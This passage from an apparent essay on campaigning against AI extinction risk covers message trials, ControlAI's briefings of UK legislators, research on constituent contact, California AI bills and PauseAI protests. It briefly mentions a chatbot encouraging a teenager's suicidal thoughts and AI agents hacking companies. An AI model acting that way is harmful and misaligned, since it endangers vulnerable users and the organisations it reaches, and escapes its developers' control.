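Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should lead with jobs and children. They expect that people who act on everyday worries will push AI up the political agenda and create demand for laws that also reduce the larger risks. Some measures could address both. If a government makes companies submit their chatbots to independent tests before children use them, it will have inspectors and a legal power to demand access, which it could later use for more dangerous systems. Whether a narrow law would expand in that way is unproven.

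Many campaigners still talk about extinction. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described an event in Berkeley where video creators who usually cover romance novels or climate change got advice on explaining that rogue AI could wipe out humankind. The argument for talking about extinction directly is that people who act because of a different harm may demand and win a remedy for that harm which leaves AI as hard to control as before.

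The London march that Transformer covered in early 2026 gives some support to this worry. PauseAI, whose speakers warned of existential risk, wants a pause. Pull the Plug, which co-organised the march, wants citizens' assemblies with legal force to decide how AI develops. A musician in the crowd suggested licensing, so that people could use AI only for approved purposes. All of them agreed that AI companies should slow down, but a government could fully adopt the musician's proposal without making a system any less likely to escape control.

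Environmental messages raise the same difficulty. Brodeur, an economist at the University of Ottawa, found that negative messages about AI's environmental effects increased support for regulation and reduced support for subsidies. The obvious regulation to ask for after such a message is a limit on water or electricity use. Social Change Lab's petition called for AI regulation in general, so signing it doesn't show whether someone wanted such a limit or something closer to a pause.

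The choice between the two approaches depends on how many people each message moves and what share of them press for something that limits the danger. If a message about extinction moves half as many people as one about the environment, the environmental message does more about AI risk only if the people it moves are more than half as likely to press for such a measure as those moved by the extinction message. If the extinction message moves only a seventh as many, that threshold falls to a seventh. The index score of 14 fits either case, and nobody seems to have measured what people ask for afterwards. A new trial could measure this by offering participants several petitions, such as one to limit water use and one to stop the development of AI that nobody can control.

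Some campaigners would rather connect AI's immediate harms to its larger risks than choose between them. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* points to the climate movement, which made a global problem tangible by tying it to immediate harms such as traffic pollution. Cathy Rogers, who works with Social Change Lab, thinks AI campaigners might learn from it because both movements deal with "things which are too terrifying to contemplate".

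This works better for some harms than for others. If a chatbot encourages a teenager's suicidal thoughts although its makers tried to prevent that, the case shows that companies can't reliably control what they build, which leads naturally to the question of what will happen when AI is far more capable. The link from job loss is weaker, because job loss mainly shows how much AI can already do. A data centre's water use isn't evidence about whether anyone can control the AI inside it, though a campaign against the building may slow construction. So the harm that scored highest in the British trial is also one of the hardest to connect honestly with loss of control.

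### Andrew Ng's objection

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches AI to a large online audience and invests in AI start-ups, objects to this kind of message testing. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Ng (2026) says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He is concerned about organisations that survey the public to find whatever messages will turn it against AI. He thinks the British trial shows that the extinction argument has largely failed, and he expects many messages about warfare and the environment instead.

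Ng thinks such campaigns lead to bad laws. His example is nuclear power. He says oil companies spread fear about it for years, so countries built fewer reactors and millions of people died early from the air pollution of other energy sources. He also believes the public already greatly overestimates the environmental harm of data centres.

He had heard of the trial through AI Panic, a newsletter by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt. Reletter's listing, *AI PANIC*, shows that the newsletter presented the trial as evidence of a shift in "AI doomers' messaging". Weiss-Blatt had earlier complained that AI safety groups were testing extinction messages and tailoring them by age, gender and politics, according to a summary in another newsletter, Ben's Bites.

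In defence of the trial, testing a message doesn't make it false. Health services test leaflets to find out which ones get people vaccinated, and few would call that propaganda if the leaflets are accurate. Social Change Lab also promised to publish its research openly, so opponents can use it too, as Ng does when he tells his readers which arguments to expect. The proposal started from polls in which most people were already concerned. Its aim was to learn why so few of them took part in anything, rather than to frighten people who feel calm.

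That defence doesn't cover every use of the results. Ng asks whether a group's position is consistent, or whether it promotes whatever will sway the public at the moment. Someone who fears extinction but talks only about water, because water scores higher, fails that test, and a friend who finds out will have good reason to distrust what they say next. Someone who worries about both can start with either if they also say which worries them more. Hoes and Gilardi's result suggests that saying so wouldn't weaken the listener's other concerns.

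### What September 2026 may have changed

These experiments measured opinion at particular moments, and the news can change it. Anger about child safety rose sharply in the British participants' written comments in the week when a scandal over fake nude images made with the chatbot Grok was at its height.

The trial came out half a year before a much larger news story about human extinction from AI. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Days later, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a senior safety researcher at a leading AI company put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than one in ten.

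Extinction may score higher now, because the warnings came from named people who had worked on the technology and ten years is within most listeners' expected lifetimes. Coxon's accusation also gives people someone to be angry with, which a warning about abstract machines does not. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) similarly argued in *Expert Comment* in October that the public should demand more than promises of economic growth from companies that warn of existential risk.

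SmarterArticles offers a less hopeful guess, without data, that many people read the news and went back to their chatbots within the hour. No one seems to have repeated the British trial since September, so for now the score of 14 is best read as a result from early 2026.

### Talking to someone in particular

Someone talking to a friend usually knows what that friend cares about, and can choose a message to suit them instead of relying on averages from trials with thousands of strangers. An engineer who distrusts appeals to emotion, for example, may respond best to the plain argument about extinction, whatever its average score. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that warnings of mortal danger moved people who already work on AI safety, but they think such people are unusual. What convinced a speaker from that group may therefore not convince others.

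Friends may be more persuasive than advertisements. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research from as far back as the 1940s that found voters took their views largely from respected people they met in their own communities. In Brodeur's experiment, messages from scientists and journalists had nearly the same effect, so formal credentials may matter less than people expect.

In an experiment with 1,794 people, *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* found that stories with a single identifiable victim raised concern more than statistics did. This was also true of an invented story set in the future, so a speaker who wants to talk about loss of control can tell a story about one victim of it, without switching to a different harm.

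It also helps to know which objection to expect. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* analysed the reasons people gave for rejecting the May 2023 statement, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The most common objection was that other problems mattered more, a natural response to a statement that made that comparison. Only 2.9% of the answers dismissed the fear as science fiction. In a conversation there is seldom any need to rank AI against war or climate change, because the friend only has to think it worth an hour of their time.

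Making AI a partisan issue may be a mistake. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and recorded whether they signed petitions on Change.org. They found widespread pessimism about AI's effect on jobs and substantial demand for government action, but concluded that politicising AI reduces its potential to mobilise people. Because the study was about jobs, this result may not apply to messages about extinction.

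Researchers have run far larger experiments on climate change, another danger that many people accept and few act on. In a study of more than 59,000 people in 63 countries, which the researchers described in Scientific American, messages of doom were highly effective at getting people to share climate information online. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Mann and Falk, 2025) tested 17 approaches on 7,624 people and found that stressing social relevance (why the subject matters to people they know) worked best for getting them to share news articles.

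Getting people to act together seems to require a more hopeful message. *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (The Stanford Daily, 2026) reports on a Stanford laboratory's test of 17 kinds of climate message on 31,324 Americans. This is a reason for someone talking about the danger of AI to also talk about what people can do. A friend who hears only that AI might kill everyone may do no more than share an article. The speaker can suggest one specific action, such as writing to a named legislator before a vote, and offer to write a letter at the same time.

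## Writing to and meeting lawmakers

A person who wants a legislator to act on AI risk can write, telephone or ask for a meeting. In the UK, the nonprofit ControlAI has used both letters and meetings in its campaign to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks. According to its published figures, about three staff working on the UK have persuaded more than 125 legislators there to sign a statement about the danger, and its supporters have sent thousands of emails to their own representatives.

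### From cold email to signature

ControlAI started in late 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* describes its method. Staff write to legislators who have never heard of them and offer a briefing, where they explain the risk and ask the legislator to sign the statement. They then ask those who sign to speak publicly in their own words, and finally to do something in Parliament, such as call a debate or amend a bill.

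In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, Leticia García Martínez counts 140 first briefings between September 2024 and February 2026. She met legislators in 126 and only their staff in the other 14. MPs made up 42% of the total, members of the House of Lords 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%. The first ten supporters were the hardest to win, because nobody wanted to go first. After 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing ControlAI to their colleagues.

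By 5 May 2026, ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings and collected 125 signatures. Of the signatories, 93 sit in Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, so about 7% of the 650 MPs had signed. The other 32 sit in the devolved legislatures and can't vote on a UK-wide law.

About 48.5% of the politicians who weren't already supporters when they met ControlAI went on to sign. This high rate excludes politicians who ignored the invitation, and those who accept a meeting are probably easier to persuade. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures. The other 47 or so politicians must have signed another way, such as by email or before their meeting began.

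Legislators' signatures have been coming in more slowly, although García Martínez writes that the message is "spreading faster and faster". ControlAI passed 100 signatures around December 2025, after about a year, or roughly eight a month. The next 25 took five months. Fortune (2026) still reported "more than 125" in July, as did ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* page in August. The most willing legislators may have signed early, and the staff had also begun asking supporters for bigger things than a signature.

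### What a signature commits a politician to

The statement begins by reporting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have called for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, which is true whatever the signatory believes. It then praises specialised AI and warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It ends by calling on the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. A legislator can sign by sending a quick email, according to ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* page, and ControlAI then displays their name and face on its website.

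A signatory has publicly accepted that superintelligence is a security threat and that some binding regulation is needed. They haven't agreed to a ban, promised to vote for any bill, or said how likely they think extinction is. Labour promised binding regulation in its 2024 manifesto, so a Labour MP who signs is only asking the government to keep that promise.

Even so, when ControlAI first showed the text to staffers and MPs, they all predicted that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction".

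Some legislators have since gone much further. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that in September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban on building superintelligence in the UK. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, had introduced a bill for such a ban three days earlier. Members of the US Congress who want a similar ban could support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

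### What the emails added

ControlAI's website has a tool that helps people email their representatives. Its UK subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails, and lgonza estimates that these alone persuaded five to ten politicians to sign. That works out at 1,000 to 2,000 emails per signature.

The form emails produced few signatures for the number sent, but each took very little time. If each took three minutes, supporters spent 500 hours in total, or 50 to 100 hours per signature. Three staff working for 16 months spent about 6,800 hours on the remaining signatures, or nearly 60 hours each. On those assumptions, an hour of sending form emails achieved almost as much as an hour of professional briefing. If supporters had spent half an hour on each email, each signature would have taken 500 to 1,000 hours at the same success rate, so a carefully written email has to be ten times as persuasive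 as a quick one to be worth the extra time.

The estimate came from people close to the campaign. Both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff helped to found, and they declare this as a conflict of interest. The estimate also counts only politicians who signed because of emails alone. García Martínez thinks the emails made MPs more willing to get involved by making the issue more prominent. If an MP accepts a briefing because 30 constituents have written, and then signs, the signature is credited to the briefing rather than the emails.

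ControlAI could test whether messages from constituents make MPs more likely to accept a meeting by choosing half of the constituencies at random, asking its subscribers there to write first, and comparing how many MPs in each half accept.

lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and finds it among the fastest at recruiting legislators for the staff it has. But the campaign with the clearest success in Parliament relied on the public. For Friends of the Earth's "Big Ask", which began in 2005, about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, 412 MPs signed a motion, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. Signing a motion costs an MP little, and most people already accepted that climate change was a problem. Still, 93 signatures at Westminster without much public pressure may be easy for a government to ignore.

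### What happens when a message arrives

A British MP has perhaps two to five staff to handle constituents' correspondence. They usually check the sender's address first, because by convention MPs act only for their own constituents. Staff can count identical emails and send everyone the same reply, so the thousandth copy takes almost no extra work, and the MP learns almost nothing new from it.

A personal letter takes the MP's office more work, because someone has to read it and respond to its points. If the MP has no position on superintelligence, the staff may have to ask for one. The MP can also forward the letter to a minister, whose department will normally reply. A constituent can therefore get an answer from the government by asking the MP to put one specific question to the minister.

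In a US congressional office, an intern or junior aide usually answers the phone, notes where the caller lives and what they want, and adds the call to a count. Calls therefore matter most in the days before a vote. In a meeting, the legislator can raise objections and the constituent can answer them. British MPs hold regular sessions to meet constituents, but Americans are more likely to meet an aide. In about nine months, ControlAI briefed 18 members of Congress and the staff of more than 90 congressional offices.

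The Congressional Management Foundation, which trains congressional offices, has surveyed their staff about how constituents influence members. Nearly all thought a constituent's visit could influence an undecided member, most thought an individual email could, and only about half thought a form email could. These are impressions, but they come from the people who sort the messages.

Legislators also have a reason to care more about letters than about polls. *Constituent pressure may be more effective than lobbying*, an LSE post (2015), argues that people who contact an office without prompting show how strongly they feel, which an answer to a pollster does not. It uses this to explain how the National Rifle Association can win on positions with less than 20% public support. Most people say they are worried about AI but few do anything about it, so a letter can show a legislator a strength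 of concern that polls don't measure.

### Experiments on constituent contact

To find out whether contact changes votes, researchers have to decide at random which legislators receive it. Otherwise, campaigners may be contacting the ones who already agree with them. Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole did this in Michigan, where a coalition wanted a law requiring schools to adopt policies against bullying. According to Bergan's account for the LSE (2015), they assigned state legislators to receive either no calls or about 22, 33 or 65, spread evenly over two weeks. A consulting firm phoned voters to find some willing to speak to their own legislator.

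Legislators who were due to receive calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. If 50 out of 100 would have voted for it anyway, calls to all 100 would have raised that to about 62.

The study was too small to show whether 65 calls had more effect than 22. If they didn't, the last 43 calls added nothing, and the first 22 added an average of about half a percentage point each. The safest inference is that a call has the most effect where few other people have called.

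Bergan's earlier experiment, in New Hampshire, produced a bigger effect with fewer messages. According to *Writing Your Representatives*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, legislators received an average of three emails and became 20 percentage points more likely to vote as the senders wanted. Three emails may be a lot for a member of New Hampshire's lower house, who represents only about 3,400 people. A British MP has about 70,000 voters, and a member of the US House has about 760,000 constituents.

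Neither result can safely be applied to AI. Few legislators wanted to be seen opposing a law against bullying, and there was little other campaigning on the bill. AI companies are lobbying hard. lgonza found records of at least 530 meetings between British ministers and the AI industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

In *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?*, Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals in 2008 and gave a random half of the legislature the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. A local group that can afford a small, honest poll might therefore have more influence by sharing the results with lawmakers than by sending more form emails, though it has to accept that the results could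 help the other side.

*The Limits of Lobbying* (2023) reports four experiments in two state legislatures, in which three professional lobbyists offered legislators their expertise. The researchers found no evidence that this changed the legislators' positions. ControlAI's briefings brought in far more signatures than its supporters' emails, which seems to contradict this result. But ControlAI had no control group, so nobody knows how many of the legislators it briefed would have signed after a two-line email. Many of them had also never considered the subject before, and it is probably easier to give someone a first opinion than to change an existing one.

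A constituent who asks for a meeting can combine the two approaches, because the legislator needs the constituent's vote and the meeting gives the constituent time to explain the problem. Torchbearer Community trains volunteers to do this but has not yet published an assessment of how well the volunteers do.

### How much to say and how much to ask for

In the 2025 LessWrong post *A case for courage*, MIRI president Nate Soares argued that people who worry about extinction should say so to politicians. He thinks that when they ask only for something modest, politicians hear a request for industry regulation rather than a warning of danger. He described a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest thing they said was that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that their own worry was superintelligence wiping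 everyone out, and that this could begin in as little as three years.

One dinner is weak evidence, and officials who agree to dine with Soares aren't typical. ControlAI's experience is better evidence for the same point, because more than 100 politicians signed a statement that insiders had said nobody would sign.

The argument for modest requests is that legislators can grant them. A small law may also lead to a bigger one, for example if it forces companies to reveal information that shows more is needed. A request that sounds extreme may end the conversation and make the next campaigner's job harder. But a legislator who has passed a small law may feel that they have dealt with AI.

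State Senator Scott Wiener has written both a stronger and a weaker AI bill in California. SB 1047, the stronger one, would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety plans, have outside auditors check that they followed them, and be able to shut a model down completely. The state could have sued a company whose model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered models because of their size, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

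A year later Newsom signed SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. It doesn't require outside audits or the ability to shut a model down. The plans have to cover the risk of a model escaping its developer's control, but a company can comply with the law and still build superintelligence.

The comparison shows that Newsom would accept a smaller request, but other things had also changed. After the veto he had asked a group of experts for advice, and SB 53 drew on their report. Several large AI companies were already publishing safety plans voluntarily, so complying took less extra work. The law also achieved less as a result, since some of those plans would have existed anyway.

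The two bills are a poor test of Soares's argument, partly because nobody has asked Newsom to sign a law that bans superintelligence. Wiener presented SB 1047 as a light-touch measure, and its opponents attacked it as a burden on industry, which is how Soares expects such debates to go. But Newsom vetoed it even though Geoffrey Hinton and other well-known scientists had supported it by speaking openly about catastrophe.

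A campaigner can be frank about the danger of AI while making a modest request. In its statement, ControlAI mentions extinction and then asks for something the government had already promised. When its supporters asked for a ban, the government refused.

This suggests that a letter writer should state their real worry in a sentence or two, then ask for something that particular legislator can do. García Martínez recalls a parliamentarian who interrupted her to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" She now mentions possible next steps earlier in the conversation. She also advises people to know which parts of a proposal are essential and to give way on the rest. *Contacting your legislator?* (Bergan, 2023) advises people to cite their sources. People writing about AI can easily do this by quoting the heads of AI companies.

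### What the campaign can take credit for

On 30 November 2026 Burnham told a committee of MPs that humans must always keep control of AI systems. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He wants the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact". The compact would ensure that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers report risks and incidents, and that independent experts check developers' work. He put these international principles ahead of a British AI bill.

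The letter of 11 September asked Burnham to use the G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. Later that month he told the United Nations that he would use it to seek a single set of global principles, as Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reported. ControlAI had been briefing legislators for two years by then, and had also briefed the Prime Minister's office, so the timing alone does not show that the letter worked.

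The order of events doesn't show that. Burnham gave other reasons in November, citing the government's AI Security Institute and his conversations with the heads of AI companies. He had spoken to Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis two days before. The institute had written to him that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The Department for Work and Pensions had also just suffered a cyberattack that he thought AI tools had probably made possible. His office's account of the speech doesn't mention ControlAI or letters from the public.

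Governments seldom credit campaigners, so the government's silence is only weak evidence that the campaign had no effect. The attack and the institute's letter also came too late to explain the speech in September. But Britain was going to chair the G20 anyway, and it had hosted the first international summit on AI safety in 2023. A prime minister looking for a subject on which Britain could lead might well have chosen AI without any letter.

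The campaign has a much stronger claim to credit for what happened in Parliament. ControlAI drew up Sobel's bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, so the bill would almost certainly not have existed in that form otherwise. However, bills from individual MPs very rarely become law. In March 2026, ControlAI also helped Sobel draft an amendment to the government's cyber security bill. The amendment, backed by eleven other MPs, would let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or an AI model in an emergency. That power would be directly relevant to loss of control over AI, but when Burnham promised in November to pass the cyber security bill, the only amendment he announced was about protecting government services from cyberattacks.

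ControlAI probably also deserves much of the credit for two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026. In November Ben Lake, a Welsh MP who had signed its statement, was due to lead the first such debate in the Commons, according to *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026). García Martínez acknowledges two other causes of the growing interest, the visible harm from deepfakes and the speed of AI development. lgonza replies that only in the UK have so many legislators spoken out about extinction, which suggests that ControlAI was responsible. But the UK's AI Security Institute and its government's promise of regulation, made before the campaign began, could also help explain the difference.

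The campaign may have helped Burnham indirectly. A prime minister takes less political risk by talking about losing control of AI when more than 90 members of Parliament have already called superintelligence a security threat. Interviews with officials, or early drafts of the two speeches, could show whether anyone in his office thought the MPs' statements reduced that risk. Comparing Britain with other G20 countries would also help. If leaders who had faced no such campaign said much the same after the same events, ControlAI probably made little difference to the speech.

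British constituents can also write to their MP about Burnham's plan. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Constituents could ask their MP to find out from the minister which of those standards would be binding on AI companies, and whether the government will legislate on its own if the G20 can't agree. The second question matters because President Trump told the same UN assembly, hours before Burnham spoke, that he would resist attempts to rein in superintelligence.

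## Street protest

Unlike a private letter to a politician, a protest also shows the press and other voters how many people care enough to give up an afternoon. Until recently, very few people did so for AI. The only people at PauseAI UK's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023, were its organiser and Joseph Miller, who now runs the group (Foot, 2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*).

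### London

On 28 February 2026 PauseAI and Pull the Plug marched from OpenAI's London office past those of Google and Meta. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 people and called it the largest protest ever to focus on AI. The previous summer's protest had drawn a few dozen. The marchers wanted the heads of AI companies to say publicly that they would support a pause. Under the conditions on PauseAI's event page, every other company and country would have to pause at the same time, with independent auditors checking, which answers the usual objection to one company stopping alone.

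The same page already listed one success, which was that Demis Hassabis had told a reporter he would support a pause. He said so before the march, so the march can't have caused it. Earlier campaigning may have encouraged him, but he had also been worried about an AI race for years.

In *One year of PauseAI UK*, the group reports that attendance at its protests had doubled roughly every seven months. A commenter pointed out that half of the February marchers came through Pull the Plug, which campaigns against AI's present harms, so only about 150 had come to call for a pause. However, *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) puts turnout at PauseAI's rally on 21 November at around 1,000, which implies that attendance has doubled every five months since February, faster than the group reported.

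The news probably contributed more to this than the organisers did. In September, after company insiders warned of extinction and AI agents hacked several companies, tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK within days, according to Foot. That week its supporters stood outside Downing Street to demand stronger safeguards, as IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reported. If 20,000 people signed up, the November rally attracted at most one in 20 of them.

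The next march, on 5 December, drew hundreds. The climate group Extinction Rebellion helped organise it, and the march's purpose was much broader. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists complaints about misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and environmental damage, but not about the danger that AI escapes human control.

### Hunger strikes and San Francisco

In September 2025 three men went on hunger strike outside AI companies. Guido Reichstadter sat outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco for about a month and demanded that the company stop trying to build ever more powerful AI. Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker, held his strike outside Google DeepMind in London. He asked its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say that DeepMind would stop releasing frontier models (the most capable ones) if the other leading companies agreed to do the same. Trazzi stopped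 after about a week on medical advice, and a man who had joined him stopped after a little over two weeks.

Neither company agreed. Hassabis's later remark supporting a pause in principle came close to what Trazzi had asked for, but it was weaker than a promise to join one. The strikes got three people a good deal of press coverage but put their health at considerable risk. They also produced a demand that Trazzi took to San Francisco, where he organised a series of marches called Stop the AI Race.

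On 21 March 2026 dozens of people gathered outside Anthropic before moving on to OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, according to *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026). *Photos* (Hunter, 2026) shows hundreds marching from OpenAI to Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 11 July. Protesters at both marches asked company heads to commit to pausing if every other major company did.

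At the September march, Trazzi instead called on San Francisco's mayor and board of supervisors to declare an AI emergency and stop the development of frontier models in the city. He had announced the march only days ahead, for a Thursday morning, and about two dozen people came, according to *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026). No declaration seems to have followed. A declaration alone would have achieved little, because the companies could move their researchers elsewhere and most of the computers that train their models are not in the city.

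The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for slower development in the month of that march, and OpenAI postponed selling shares to the public. This timing is weak evidence that the march had much effect. Two days before it, Barmann (2026), in *Tuesday Morning Topline*, had already reported the postponed share sale and the support of Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, for a slowdown.

Climate activists, civil rights leaders and trade unionists founded Irreplaceable in August. On 20 October the group held a walkout in 50 American cities and college campuses. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reported about two dozen people outside OpenAI, some with signs about data centres and water. The protesters wanted AI development to stop while Congress set rules. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists Humans in Control, the volunteer group described earlier, as a partner.

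### How a march might work

A protest can draw attention to an issue by getting it into the news. It can also show politicians that some voters care strongly and recruit people who go on to do other work.

The political scientists Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave tested how protests affect politicians in *Demonstrating Power* (2017). They showed Belgian elected officials television reports of a demonstration, varying the number of protesters, how far they agreed with each other, how respectable they looked and how committed they seemed. Numbers and agreement had the most effect on what the politicians thought and intended to do.

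AI protests are weak in both size and agreement on demands. An official who sees 24 people outside OpenAI may reasonably conclude that hardly any voters feel strongly about AI, whatever they tell pollsters. Organisers can get bigger crowds by working with people who oppose data centres or want to protect artists, but then the crowd no longer agrees on what it wants. A precise demand can also attract people. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, the novelist Robin Sloan (2026) explains that he joined the July march because of the proposed conditional pause, and wouldn't have gone to a general protest against AI.

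PauseAI UK's most ambitious hope is that small protests will prepare it for a large one. If an AI disaster frightened the country, the group's volunteers could bring a million people to Westminster, forcing the prime minister to open negotiations for a pause. The commenter who recounted the February march estimated a 50% chance that growth continues, a 10% chance of a big enough disaster and a 10% chance that the government then acts, or 0.5% overall. These are guesses, and the overall chance would be higher if the disaster itself also pushed the government to act. But even 0.5% could justify PauseAI UK's budget of about £100,000 a year, if the pause worked and the group's preparations made the march possible.

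Events in September 2026 partly tested the plan. Frightening news brought in recruits, but the biggest London rally that followed was a thousandth the size of the one in the plan.

*Freeze AI!* (Lovely, 2026) draws lessons for AI from the American nuclear freeze campaign. The campaign asked the United States and the Soviet Union to both stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons at the same time, with each able to check on the other. PauseAI asks much the same of AI companies. About a million people rallied in New York in June 1982, and the House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution the next year. The superpowers never agreed to a freeze, but in 1987 they signed a treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles. Historians still argue over how much of that was due to the protests.

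### What rain reveals

Large protests tend to happen where people already care about the issue, so a place that has one and then votes differently may have been about to do so anyway. Researchers get round this by using the weather. Rain keeps some people at home, and whether it rains on a particular day has little to do with local politics. Comparing places that had rain with similar places that stayed dry shows what the extra protesters achieved:

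votes gained per protester = difference in votes ÷ difference in protesters

In an invented example, protests draw an average of 200 people in counties with dry weather and 120 in rainy ones, and a party later gets an average of 800 more votes in the dry counties. Each extra protester then accounts for 10 votes.

In *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), Andreas Madestam, Daniel Shoag and colleagues applied this method to the Tea Party, a conservative movement that held rallies across the United States on 15 April 2009. They estimated that each extra protester gained the Republicans 7 to 14 votes in the 2010 elections. Members of Congress from districts with larger rallies also voted more conservatively. Daniel Hungerman and Vivek Moorthy found that places with bad weather on the first Earth Day, in 1970, had weaker support for environmental spending and more polluted air years later.

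Rain affects many things besides protest attendance, and if any of them also changes votes, the method wrongly attributes that change to the protests. The political scientist Jonathan Mellon has listed nearly 200 variables that other studies link to the weather. This matters less for rain on one day, 18 months before an election, but it is still a reason not to take the estimate of seven to 14 votes too literally.

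Other evidence is less encouraging. Amory Gethin and Vincent Pons studied 14 American protest movements from 2017 to 2022, including some of the largest in the country's history. They found that the protests caused a lot of activity online but did not change opinions or votes, except for the wave of protests after a policeman murdered George Floyd in 2020.

The Tea Party may have done better because its rallies led to local groups that kept organising. It also had a party to vote for and an election coming. AI protesters in London have neither, and there are far fewer of them. Even if each of the 1,000 people at the November rally had gained 14 votes for some party, that party would have gained an average of only about 22 votes in each of Britain's 650 constituencies.

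One more marcher adds very little to a crowd of 1,000, because reporters would describe 1,001 people in the same way. But in a town that has never had an AI protest, one more person may determine whether there is an event to report. Judging by the Tea Party, someone who goes to a march and then joins a local group probably adds more by joining than by marching.

### Reading about a protest

Most people encounter protests only in the news. Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports early results from a British trial of how this coverage affects readers. The researchers collected every mainstream article about disruptive environmental protests published over two years and picked 100 at random, favouring those with more readers. They showed each article to about 26 people, then compared these 2,573 readers with 649 people who were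 shown no article.

| Measure | Without an article | Change after reading one |
|---|---|---|
| Names the environment as a top problem for the UK | 13% | up 13 |
| Supports three environmental policies, on average | 47% | up 3 |
| Sees themselves as an environmentalist | 54% | down 5 |

The changes appear to be percentage points, since anything smaller would be hard to detect in a trial of this size. Reading an article had no measurable effect on people's concern about climate change or what they intended to do about it.

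The rise in salience is large but is the result most likely to fade, because people had just read about the environment when the researchers asked. Vandeweerdt considers the other two changes more important and leans towards thinking the protests did more good than harm. In a straw poll of 12 colleagues, six agreed that the gain in policy support mattered more than the loss of identity, one thought the opposite, and five found it too uncertain to say.

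AI protests could gain more from coverage, because fewer people have a settled view of what governments should do about AI. But they get much less of it. Several national papers covered the February march because it was the largest so far, and organisers can't repeat that unless their marches keep growing. The march caused little disruption beyond briefly stopping traffic on one main road. Nobody has tested whether news of an orderly march has the same effects, and the British trial of messages about AI described earlier didn't test protests.

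### Hostile coverage and disruption

Four days after the September march in San Francisco, Eastman (2026) mocked it on the conservative site Legal Insurrection as the work of "a small but vocal contingent", under the headline *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*. Welborn (2026) repeated the headline on another conservative site, HotAir, later that week.

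The matching T-shirts show that the protest was planned, but most protests are, and Trazzi had advertised this one openly. "Manufactured" suggests that the protesters didn't mean what they said, and the T-shirts aren't evidence of that. Still, the charge is easier to make against two dozen people than against a thousand. Two hostile articles are too few to show a general backlash. The greater risk is that conservatives come to see worry about AI as a left-wing cause, and a coalition made up largely of progressive groups makes that more likely.

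In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found in a series of experiments that tactics such as blocking roads and damaging property reduced support for a movement because onlookers identified less with the protesters. The fall in environmentalist identity in the British trial is consistent with this finding.

A radical group can nevertheless help a moderate one. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed the same people before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil blocked London's orbital motorway in 2022. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a much milder organisation. The study had no control group, and two of its authors work at Social Change Lab, which is sympathetic to protest. If the effect is real, blockading an AI company might make ControlAI's briefings seem more reasonable,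 though the protesters would become less popular and might get criminal records.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

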